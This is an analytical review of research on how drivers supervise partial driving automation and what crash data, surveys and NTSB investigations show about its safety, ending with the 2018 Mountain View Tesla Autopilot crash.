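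## What drivers do and believe when the car steers

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cars with cameras and record every trip for weeks or months, with no experimenter on board. These studies are good evidence of drivers' habits, including how attentively they supervise steering assistance on ordinary trips such as the drive to work. They are weaker evidence of whether drivers would cope with a dangerous steering failure, because such failures are too rare to be recorded often.

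### How much drivers use the systems

Most drivers leave the simpler systems on. Mueller reports on more than 2,000 vehicles that arrived at the dealerships of six carmakers in 2023. Among those with both lane departure warning and prevention, 76% had both switched on and another 11% had only the warning on. Among vehicles that could only warn, 57% had the warning on.

Drivers vary widely in how much they use partial automation. In one Volvo trial, they used it for between 0.2% and 65% of their miles on motorways and similar limited-access roads. People who used General Motors' Super Cruise did so for an average of 40% of the miles on which it was available, but drivers of 28% of equipped vehicles never used it. If users and non-users drive similar distances, Super Cruise steers for about 29% of the eligible miles across all equipped cars. If it changed crash risk by 20% while it was on,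 a comparison of equipped and unequipped cars would show a difference of less than 6% on those roads, which is easy to miss.

Drivers' use of automation also varies by road type. Reagan, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring adult drivers' use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation*, found that volunteers used automation most on interstates, other freeways and expressways, where they had some form of it on for 39.5% of their miles. That figure includes miles driven with only adaptive cruise control on.

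### Bends and the comparison of risk

Even on a motorway, drivers use the systems more in some places than in others. In *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, Hu, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) studied trips in two Range Rover Evoques with adaptive cruise control and two Volvo S90s that also had lane centering. According to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Research Indicates Curves Problem for Driving Automation* (2021), the systems were often off on some of the sharper bends, either because the driver had switched them off or because they had shut off automatically.

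This can make a system that prevents no crashes look safe. Suppose a tenth of all motorway miles are on bends, where crashes are three times as frequent per mile as on straights. Drivers use lane centering on 40% of straight miles and 10% of bend miles, and it has no effect on crashes. The crash rate with the system on will still be 18% lower than with it off, because drivers steer most of the bend miles by hand.

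Crash counts can also mislead when the steering system switches off in the middle of a bend. If the car runs off the road two seconds later, the system was off at the moment of impact, and a careless analyst will attribute the crash to manual driving. A fair comparison of assisted and manual driving needs the same kind of road, the same bends and a rule for classifying crashes that happen soon after a handover.

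### Getting used to Pilot Assist

In the best-known field trial of how drivers' habits change, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten people a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, which required hands on the wheel. The longer the drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually, which suggests that the steering assistance made the difference.

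IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), as corrected, reports that drivers were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Older accounts give 2 and 12 times because errors in coding the video made the original figures wrong.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) recoded these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups, for a total of 29 people and 139 hours on limited-access roads. The percentages below are the share of time drivers spent on a task that occupied their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming.

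| Group and weeks | Manual driving | Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The threefold rise in group A looks rather different here, because these drivers were unusually careful with Pilot Assist at first and by the end were about as distracted as when they drove by hand. But in the last two weeks they had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist, against 0.6% when driving manually. The figure of 17 comes from this comparison, although IIHS describes it as a change since the start of the trial, for which the 2024 ratio is 9.6. The 95% confidence interval for the 17 runs from 3.4 to 88, and 6.2% of one hour is less than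 four minutes, shared among ten people. I find the direction of the difference believable, but I would not rely on its size.

Group C provides much better evidence because its drivers used Pilot Assist for 26 hours. They were distracted about a third of the time from the start. After adjusting for differences between drivers, Reagan and colleagues estimated that the odds of distraction in the first two weeks were 2.25 times those in manual driving (interval 1.10 to 4.58). In the last two weeks the ratio was 1.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

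### Owners and borrowers in Virginia

*Understanding the Impact of Technology* (Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich, 2019) compared two larger sets of recordings from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. A journal published the comparison in 2021. One set covered 50 people driving their own cars for a year, and the other covered 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks.

The researchers compared short samples of the owners' driving with steering and speed assistance on to samples with both available but off, matched by driver, weekday, time of day and speed. With both on, the owners had 1.8 times the odds of doing a task that occupied their eyes or hands. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so if drivers did such a task in 30% of samples with assistance off, they would do one in about 44% of samples with it on. The owners also looked at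 things unrelated to driving more often and for longer with both systems on. During a secondary task in that condition, their eyes were off the road ahead for almost 30% of the time.

The borrowers, by contrast, were more distracted when driving manually. Dunn and colleagues attribute this difference to experience: newcomers distrust the system and test it, while experienced users begin to rely on it too much. This is plausible, but the two groups differed in more than experience. The owners had chosen to buy these cars, and the researchers did not match the borrowers' samples in the same way. Several of the owners' cars had only lane departure prevention, so "both on" did not always mean partial automation. The Volvo borrowers in group C also became distracted without having owned the car for a year.

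The reassuring result for borrowers did not extend to drowsiness, which appeared in 5.4% of their samples with both systems on, more than in any other mode. Speeding showed no clear pattern. With assistance on, owners made fewer errors of judgement, which were mostly speeding (11% of samples against 17.5%), while borrowers sped more (19% against 16%).

NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* is often contrasted with studies that found distraction. Its 120 drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both features on, and it found no relationship between using the features and doing non-driving tasks. But these are almost certainly the same 120 borrowers as in Dunn's study, so the two results should count as one. Noble and colleagues' 2021 paper, which researchers often cite next to Dunn's, calls for the same caution because its 148 samples came from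 19 drivers in the Virginia owners' project. It found that drivers spent more time looking away from the road and browsed their phones more with the systems on.

The newest analysis, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It combined four sets of recordings, covering drivers with and without Level 2 experience and some in cars with no automation. Drivers took up secondary tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 systems were on than when they were available but off. Some of the recordings may also have been used in earlier studies, but the findings are now fairly consistent in direction.

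### Tesla and Cadillac drivers

For *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), Morando and colleagues filmed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after the drivers engaged Autopilot, glances downwards and to the centre screen rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Boredom can hardly have set in so quickly, so either the drivers relaxed as soon as the car took over, or they had switched Autopilot on because they wanted to do something else.

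In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) modelled drivers' glances before and after 290 occasions on which they switched Autopilot off without any emergency. Drivers looked away from the road more often and for longer with Autopilot on. The comparison is close because it involves the same person on the same road. But people often take over because they are about to do something that needs attention, such as leave the motorway, so some of their extra watchfulness afterwards is due to the manoeuvre.

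Drivers new to Autopilot learn how much inattention the system allows. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 of them a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the cars issued 3,858 reminders to steer, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, in the seconds around the mildest reminders, time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and glances away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points. Mild reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while those that escalated fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

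The drivers had learned to respond to the car's reminders just in time. Mueller and colleagues studied only the seconds around reminders, so their figures do not measure total inattention on a trip, but they do show that drivers adapt to whatever the car enforces, for better or worse. Drivers also differed greatly, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

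Gershon, who led an MIT study of Cadillac's hands-free Super Cruise system published in 2021, was surprised by how often drivers took over (Dalgaard, 2021, *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation*). Control passed between driver and system about ten times per trip. In related recordings of 14 people who each had a Cadillac CT6 for a month, the system itself ended assistance 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles. Few of these drivers can have had the uneventful half hour that worried Bainbridge.

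### Added danger or well-chosen moments

Klauer and colleagues, cited by Dunn and colleagues, found that in ordinary driving the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers had their eyes off the road for more than two seconds in total. Whether the same holds when the car is steering depends on when the driver looks away.

Suppose a driver looks away 20% of the time and the car makes a serious steering error once every 1,000 miles. If glances and errors are unrelated, an error will occur while the driver is looking away once every 5,000 miles. But if the driver looks away only on easy stretches, where errors are a tenth as frequent as average, this will happen once every 50,000 miles. A camera pointed at the driver's face would record 20% in both cases.

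Drivers probably adapt their use of automation and their attention to the situation, at least to some extent. They switch automation off before roadworks, bad weather and bends. Morando's *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* concludes, from recordings of drivers using adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, that glances depend closely on the situation, including the light and whether there is a car in front. In early MIT results on Autopilot, which Dunn and colleagues call surprising and preliminary, drivers either anticipated tricky situations or responded to them at once.

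Some of the growth in distraction may also have little to do with automation. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, 30 people each drove one of five cars for six to eight weeks. They did more secondary tasks over time whether or not the automation was on, so they may have been getting used to the car. The Volvo trial supports this, because groups A and C also became more distracted in manual driving.

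LeBlanc and colleagues recorded Cadillac drivers and found, as Cicchino reports, that hard braking was more likely in manual driving or with adaptive cruise control than with Super Cruise on, under similar conditions. This is encouraging if Super Cruise caused the difference. But even when road and weather are matched, a driver who sees trouble ahead may take over before braking hard, and the braking then counts as manual.

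Partial automation may even free some attention for the road. In one test on public roads, researchers checked whether drivers had noticed a giant pink teddy bear on another car. People familiar with partial automation were more aware of the bear with the system on, while newcomers were less aware.

Still, choosing easy moments protects drivers only from hazards they can foresee, such as heavy traffic or a sharp bend. The software can mistake a tar seam for a lane line, and drivers may not notice the seam in advance or may think it harmless. The car can then follow the false line even on a quiet, straight road, where a sensible person would choose to read a message, leaving the driver about a second to react. Drivers also cannot choose when they become drowsy.

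I read the studies as establishing that drivers, at least regular users, watch the road less and hold the wheel less when the car steers, and that each glance away probably adds less danger than it would in manual driving. How much less is unknown. The AAA Foundation and Virginia Tech are now studying more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), they will examine whether people switch the system on when they plan a distracting task or feel sleepy. This is the right question because a driver who would have texted anyway may be safer with the car steering, but one who texts only because the car is steering is taking a new risk.

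### What owners think the car can do

Many regular users of partial automation overestimate what their car does. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a survey of about 600 regular users, roughly 200 each with Cadillac, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla cars. According to IIHS's account of the survey, *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users, 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

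Users were also more likely to do non-driving tasks with the system on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. They may be right. Reagan and colleagues grant that, all else being equal, the same distraction should be safer with the car's support, but nobody has demonstrated this, and it would not mean that the task is safe.

The survey covered regular users and left out people who had tried the system and stopped using it, so its percentages do not describe everyone who owns such a car.

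A later IIHS survey asked 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla vehicles about taking their hands off the wheel. The Verge Today (2024) reported that Ford and Nissan/Infiniti owners, whose systems tolerate small steering adjustments, were 40–48% less likely than General Motors and Tesla owners to say they would do so. Each group included one brand that allowed hands-free driving and one that did not, so that feature alone probably does not explain the difference. However, the brands differ in many other ways, and what drivers say they would do is weaker evidence than recordings of what they do.

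Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that preferences among American drivers in general shifted towards Level 2 (partial automation) between 2019 and 2025. The most common worry at every level of automation was a malfunction.

### What a name suggests

In a survey published in 2020, Teoh, an IIHS researcher, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five partial automation systems, giving them the product names but not the makers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than a third thought so for any of the other four names, including "Super Cruise", the system that actually allowed hands-free driving.

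The survey shows that a name alone can mislead people who know nothing else about a product, but not how long the effect lasts once they own the car. Owners soon learn much more from the steering itself, and weeks of good steering may build more trust than any name. Automotive Fleet reported that the differences between Cadillac, Nissan and Tesla owners led IIHS to suggest that design and marketing might both contribute to the misconceptions. That comparison cannot separate the effects of design and marketing, and people who choose a Tesla may differ from people who choose a Nissan before they have driven either.

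The Volvo trial provides an accidental hint about the effect of presentation, because the groups drove the same model but were trained differently. Researchers stressed the automation's limits to groups A and B, but for group C they stressed its benefits and demonstrated it first. Group C then used Pilot Assist far more and was distracted from the first weeks. But its drivers also spent more time on motorways, and their cars had newer software that steered more continuously, so the training may have had little effect. A clean test would be to give two similar groups the same car under two different names and film them for a few months.

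## What crash statistics show

A driver who looks away more often may still crash less if the car steers well enough. Crash statistics are the most direct evidence on this because they record crashes rather than driver behavior. Their main weakness is that police reports and insurance claims generally do not record whether the steering assistance was on, so most researchers compare cars that have a system with cars that do not.

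Lane departure prevention, which makes brief steering corrections, modestly reduces the number of cars that run off the road. The large American studies have found no convincing further reduction from lane centering, which steers continuously.

### Comparing cars with and without a system

A fair comparison needs a measure of how much people drive the cars. When researchers lack mileage data, they often use a second type of crash as a stand-in, a method called quasi-induced exposure. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) uses crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Steering assistance should hardly affect these crashes, and a car that spends more time in traffic will have more of them. The number of road-departure crashes for each crash of this kind then serves as a crash rate.

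The study links 98 million vehicles from nine carmakers to police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023. The table gives its counts of single-vehicle road departures. The raw differences are calculated from these counts, and the last column shows the differences after PARTS adjusted for other factors, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Equipment | Road departures | Hit from behind | Departures per 1,000 rear hits | Raw difference | Adjusted reduction |
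|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering assistance | 133,761 | 586,899 | 228 | | |
| Warning only | 20,530 | 98,405 | 209 | 8% lower | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and prevention | 31,408 | 202,283 | 155 | 32% lower | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, prevention and lane centering | 17,819 | 131,119 | 136 | 40% lower | 4% (1 to 8) |

The adjustment accounts for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type and model year, among other factors. It removes most of the raw difference, which evidently has more to do with who drives newer cars, and where, than with steering assistance. A small error in the adjustment could be as large as the remaining effect.

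Two parts of the method are open to doubt. Cars tend to run off the road in rural areas with high speed limits, while rear-end crashes happen more in traffic, so the rear hits may not measure the right kind of driving. Few cars built since 2020 lack these systems, so for those years PARTS assumed that crash rates kept falling from one model year to the next at the pace of 2015 to 2019.

### Warnings and brief corrections

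The highest estimate comes from a Swedish study, *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (Sternlund, Strandroth and colleagues, 2017), which compared Volvo cars with and without lane departure warning or lane keeping aid. It matched the cars by model, model year and low-speed automatic braking, and used rear-end and similar crashes to measure exposure. On roads with speed limits of 70 km/h or more and no ice or snow, cars with the systems had about half the risk of a single-car or head-on injury crash.

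*Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) used crashes from 25 US states between 2009 and 2015. It compared the number of crashes among cars with lane departure warning to the number expected from the same models without it. ForConstructionPros' *Lane-Departure, Blind-Spot Detection Technology Slashes Crashes* reports that cars with the warning had 11% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes.

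Automotive Fleet's *How Lane Departure Warning Works* gives a much larger figure from the same research, an 86% lower rate of fatal crashes. There were too few fatal crashes for the full model, so this figure comes from a simpler analysis that did not adjust for the drivers' age, sex and insurance risk. For crashes of all severities, the simpler analysis found an 18% reduction, compared with 11% in the full model, so careful drivers probably explain part of the apparent benefit.

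*Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the first large PARTS analysis, covered 47 million vehicles and 13 states and found no significant effect for lane departure warning alone. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the newer 16-state data to study injury crashes. The best estimate for fatal crashes comes from *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024), an NHTSA analysis of the national register of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022.

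| Study | System | Crashes counted | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sternlund and colleagues | Warning or prevention, Volvo | Single-car and head-on injury crashes on faster roads without ice or snow | 53% |
| Cicchino, 2018 | Warning | Single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes | 11% (21% for crashes with injuries) |
| Aukema and colleagues | Warning and prevention | Single-vehicle road departures | 8% (5 to 12) |
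| PARTS, January 2025 | Warning and prevention | Single-vehicle road departures | 5% (3 to 8) |
| PARTS, November 2025 | Warning and prevention | Single-vehicle road departures with moderate or worse injury | 9% (5 to 13) |
| Scharber | Warning and prevention | Fatal single-vehicle road departures | 24% (2 to 42) |

Scharber also lists estimates for single makers, including 15% for General Motors cars on roads with limits above 30 mph and 9% for Toyotas.

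The benefit appears to grow with the severity of the crash, but PARTS found no statistically significant difference between injury levels, and Scharber's interval is too wide to be conclusive. A larger benefit in severe crashes would be plausible, since a correction that comes too late to keep the car on the road may still reduce the angle at which it leaves. Scharber warns that cars with lane departure prevention also tend to have automatic braking and blind spot warning, which may account for some of the 24%.

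Mueller reports that lane departure warning has reduced police-reported crashes of the kind it is meant to prevent, but has not reduced insurance claim rates. Both findings can be true because insurers also pay for many bumps in car parks, where the warning does not help.

### Why the American estimates are low

These studies count every car built with the system, even if the driver had switched it off and it could not prevent a crash. Many of the crashes happened when drivers used the systems less than they do now. In surveys of cars at dealerships, the share with the system on rose from 51% to 87% in eight years, according to Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts*. PARTS also found a smaller benefit in fleet vehicles than in privately bought ones, possibly because fleet drivers switch the systems off more often.

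Lane-keeping systems also cannot prevent crashes that happen below their minimum operating speed. Scharber puts the average minimum at 36 mph (58 km/h) for 2023 models, with a range from 28 to 47 mph. Of the 6,836 fatal road departures in 2022, about three-quarters happened on roads with a speed limit of at least 40 mph.

Many cars leave their lane, even on fast roads, for reasons that a brief correction cannot fix. *The Safety Potential and Effectiveness of Lane Departure Warning Systems*, a Swedish thesis, covers 100 fatal single-vehicle and head-on crashes in which the driver had not first lost control. Of these, 51 began with an unintentional drift, and the rest involved a deliberate lane change or an evasive manoeuvre. A warning might have prevented 33 to 38 of the 51 drift crashes.

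The percentage therefore depends heavily on how researchers define a relevant crash. PARTS counts most single-vehicle crashes in which the car first left the road, including ones that began with a skid. Scharber excludes skids and swerves to avoid an animal or another vehicle, and Sternlund and colleagues exclude crashes on icy or slow roads. As an invented example, if 40% of the crashes PARTS counts were drifts at a speed where the system works, half the drivers had it on, and it prevented a quarter of those drivers' drift crashes, the measured reduction would be 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%. A 5% result for all cars is thus compatible with a much larger benefit for a driver who leaves the system on.

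### Adding lane centering

In the PARTS data, the reduction in road departures was 4% with lane centering and 5% without it. This suggests that continuous steering does not prevent many more crashes than a brief correction.

The injury results look slightly better for lane centering, but they do not show that it adds a benefit. For moderate or worse injuries, where the samples are larger, the estimated reductions are 11% (5 to 16) with lane centering and 9% (5 to 13) without it, which is no real difference. For fatal and serious crashes, only cars with all three functions had a statistically significant reduction, of 12% (1 to 21). PARTS describes the benefit of this combination as the greatest and most consistent, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ.

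In the January analysis, cars with all three functions also had the smallest benefit on roads with limits of 65 mph or more. Drivers use lane centering mostly on such roads, so an effective system should have its largest benefit there. PARTS calls its speed limit results unintuitive, and the pattern did not reappear in the November analysis, so it may be due to chance.

### Nissan and BMW crash rates

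PARTS could not isolate the motorways and similar roads that carmakers design partial automation for. Cicchino isolated those roads in her 2024 study, which covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from model years 2013 to 2017. She used police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 and estimated mileage from odometer readings.

For lane departures, she counted single-vehicle crashes and sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, excluding any car that was changing lanes, merging or turning. She then compared cars that had both partial automation and lane departure prevention with cars that had only lane departure prevention. She used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than chance alone would produce, and controlled for the state, the model year, and the driver's age and sex. For BMWs, she also controlled for the car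 model and special headlights.

The results are rate ratios, so 0.75 means a crash rate 25% lower.

| Partial automation compared with crash avoidance alone | Nissan | BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Lane departures, limited-access roads | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) |
| Lane departures, limited-access roads in the dark | 0.57 (0.35–0.94) | No significant difference |
| Lane departures, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) | No significant difference |
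| Rear-end crashes, limited-access roads | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | Not analysed |
| Rear-end crashes, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) | Not analysed |

Nissan's system was associated with a quarter fewer lane departure crashes on limited-access roads, but the difference was slightly larger on slow roads, which undermines the conclusion that the system was the cause. At low speeds, Nissan's lane centering works only behind another vehicle, and drivers seldom use partial automation on local streets. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference should have nearly vanished on slow roads.

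Dividing one result by the other (0.75/0.69) removes the effect of whatever makes these cars safer on every kind of road. The ratio is 1.09, or 9% more lane departure crashes than expected. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.65, so the data are compatible with a substantial benefit, a substantial harm or no effect.

Something else about these Rogues or their owners probably explains much of the difference. IIHS (2024) suggests the headlights as an explanation. Rogues of this age had headlights that IIHS rated "poor" unless the buyer chose a better package, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have the better ones. This fits the larger difference in the dark, but headlights with the better rating cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, so they are unlikely to explain the whole 43%. People who pay extra for driver assistance may also drive more carefully.

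The slow-road comparison is also weakened by missing data, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had gone but not on which roads. If unequipped Rogues covered 30% of their miles on limited-access roads and those with partial automation covered 40%, the true rate ratio on limited-access roads would be 0.56 instead of 0.75, and the apparent benefit on slow roads would partly reflect where the cars were driven. The comparison could therefore hide a real effect on limited-access roads, but there is no evidence that the two groups differed so much.

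The crash counts for both makes are too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Nissans with partial automation had 69 relevant lane departure crashes, and BMWs with it had 72. If drivers use a system so little that it lowers the crash rate across all equipped cars by only 6%, researchers would need roughly 4,000 crashes in each group to detect the difference reliably, by a standard calculation. The BMW result therefore rules out a very large benefit across all equipped cars, but not a useful one for drivers who use the system often.

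### Insurance claims and Super Cruise

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which works with IIHS, compared insurance claims for the same Nissan and BMW models in 2021. Its data come from insurers that cover 85% of privately owned passenger vehicles in the United States. For Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking, claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower. Adaptive cruise control and partial automation brought no further reduction.

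Among BMWs, the same claims were 13% lower with collision warning and automatic braking, and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no significant further reduction. Cicchino found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had a better automatic braking system, which combined radar with a camera and on some models worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph. It was unclear which of the two had prevented the crashes, so she left BMW's rear-end crashes out of her own study.

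Insurance claims are an imprecise measure of lane centering's effect on crashes. They do not show the type of road, and they include so many minor low-speed collisions that a benefit on motorways would be hard to detect.

Super Cruise is a better test in one respect, because General Motors allows it only on certain roads. Cicchino reports that Leslie and colleagues (2022) compared General Motors vehicles with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and found no meaningful difference in the risk of rear-end or lane departure crashes. This study also compared vehicles by whether they had the system, not whether drivers were using it.

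### The case for calling it a convenience feature

IIHS's president, David Harkey, has compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats". Cicchino likewise argues that people should think of it as a convenience feature unless strong evidence shows that it improves safety.

Partial automation could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, only 6% of police-reported crashes in the US were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation on half of their interstate miles, even a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of all crashes. Automatic braking, which halves rear-end crashes, and lane departure prevention already prevent some of these. The potential reduction in deaths is larger. Mueller cites an estimate that flawless automation on every interstate mile would reduce crash deaths by 17%.

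Lane centering could in theory prevent crashes that systems making only brief steering corrections cannot, where a car has too little room to recover once it leaves its lane. However, worn markings and bad weather are likely to stop both types of system from working, since they rely on much the same sensors.

"Convenience feature" is a sensible label for steering assistance when a buyer is deciding whether to pay for safety. It is less apt as a description of risk because steering assistance, unlike conveniences such as heated seats, can tempt drivers to stop watching the road. The studies are too small to rule out either a moderate increase or a moderate reduction in crashes. They also cover early systems, and newer ones may perform better or worse.

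### Crashes per mile

Some carmakers say their systems improve safety. Tesla has published a lower crash rate for miles driven with Autopilot on than for miles driven with only its active safety systems on. Figures like these have an important advantage over the studies above because the carmaker knows whether the system was on, but Tesla's two sets of miles were driven on different roads.

Interstates carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino, so they had about a third as many crashes per mile driven as other roads. If drivers used a system on 40% of their interstate miles and nowhere else, and it had no effect on safety, they would still have 64% fewer crashes per mile with the system on than with it off.

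Goodall (2024), in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*, adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving. Cicchino reports that this narrowed the gap between crash rates with and without Autopilot. The gap Tesla published was therefore too large, but Autopilot may still affect crash rates.

Miles driven with and without assistance also differ in more than road type. Drivers switch assistance off in bends and bad weather, so the miles driven without it are more dangerous. Driver age matters too. In Cicchino's analysis of the Rogue, drivers under 25 had 2.4 times the lane departure crash rate of those aged 25 to 64, and drivers over 65 had about half the rate of that middle group. If a maker compares its customers with all American drivers, the result may therefore reflect who can afford the car rather than the effect of the system. A convincing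 per-mile comparison would have to follow the same drivers with and without the system.

### What the Standing General Order reports can show

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring manufacturers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the outcome was serious enough, such as a death, an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital. The 30-second window is useful because it includes crashes in which the driver took over just before impact, but it also includes some that had nothing to do with the automation.

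Carmakers can report only the crashes they learn about, and the NTSB found that they differ in how many crashes they report and how they learn of them. Ford submitted 35 Level 2 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them for fatal crashes. In 16 of the 35 cases, its source was the driver or the driver's representative. Ford's database entries list data sent by the car as the source in only two cases, and in one of those the description indicates that the driver reported the crash. Ford learned of others from an NTSB inquiry and a search of social media.

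Ford's cars transmit data, but not direct signs of a crash such as an airbag deployment. A maker whose cars automatically send such signals would file more reports even if its cars crashed no more often. If two makers each had 100 reportable crashes, and the first learned of all of them while the second learned of only 25, the first maker's cars would appear four times as dangerous. The NTSB concludes that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

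The reports are still useful for finding problems. A few crashes of the same kind, such as cars driving into stationary vehicles, can justify an investigation without any estimate of how common they are. But the reports cannot support a ranking of makers or a claim that partial automation is safer or more dangerous than manual driving, because the data collected under the order do not include the number of miles people drove with the systems on.

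Researchers need mileage data to compare crash rates. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, voluntarily publishes its mileage. Mueller describes an IIHS study that used this data to compare Waymo with human drivers in the same cities and years. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people tend to report to the police. To make a similar comparison for partial automation, researchers would need the miles driven with the system on and off, separated by type of road, and a complete record of crashes in both conditions.

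## What crash and defect investigations found

Crash investigators can often establish whether a car was steering itself, a detail police reports leave out, because many cars store a few seconds of data on speed, steering and pedals. Two American agencies do most of this work. The NTSB chooses individual crashes, determines a probable cause and makes nonbinding recommendations. NHTSA looks for defects across whole model ranges and can force a recall. It typically starts with a preliminary evaluation and proceeds to an engineering analysis if its concerns persist.

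Crash and defect investigations are the best evidence of how driver supervision breaks down, but they can't be used to measure how often it does, because no one investigates the trips in which a driver caught the same kind of system error in time.

### A false lane in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was heading south on US-101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. Its lane continued along the motorway, while the lane to its left exited ahead to another road. A gore area, the paved wedge between diverging lanes, separated the two. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the car moved left into the gore area and hit a damaged crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier. The 38-year-old driver died.

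The timings below come from data stored in the car, as reported in CollisionWeek's *NTSB Says Tesla Crash Investigation Demonstrates Limitations of Today's ADAS Systems* (2020) and GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*.

| Time before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | The car follows another vehicle at 64–66 mph, about 25 m behind it. The driver has set the cruise control to 75 mph. |
| 5.9 s | Autosteer turns the car left towards the gore, 171 m from the crash cushion. It detects no steering force from the driver, then or later. |
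| 3.9 s | The cruise control no longer detects a vehicle ahead and starts to accelerate from 61.9 mph. |
| About 3.5 s | The car is near the middle of the gore and tracks the painted lines on both sides of it. |
| 0 s | The car hits the crash cushion at 70.8 mph (114 km/h). Neither the driver nor the car has braked, and the car has given no collision warning. |

The software had lost the lines of the car's lane and begun to follow lines to the left. GlobalSpec reports that it then classed the right-hand edge of the gore as a "high-confidence lane line". The failure was silent because the software had found what looked like a good lane. With no vehicle ahead in the false lane, the cruise control sped the car up by 9 mph, which raised its energy at impact by about 31%.

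Almost six seconds passed between the wrong turn of the wheel and the impact, so a driver who was watching would have had time to steer back. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) says that the driver had reported Autopilot steering towards the same area on earlier trips, and that data from the car showed him correcting it. He had learned where the system was weak, as drivers are supposed to, but this did not help him on the morning of the crash because he was probably looking at his phone, where a game was the frontmost open application.

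The NTSB found that Autopilot had steered into the gore because of its limitations, and that the driver had not responded because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on the system. It listed the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. It also held that the driver's injuries were more severe because an earlier crash had wrecked the crash cushion and the highway patrol had not reported the damage.

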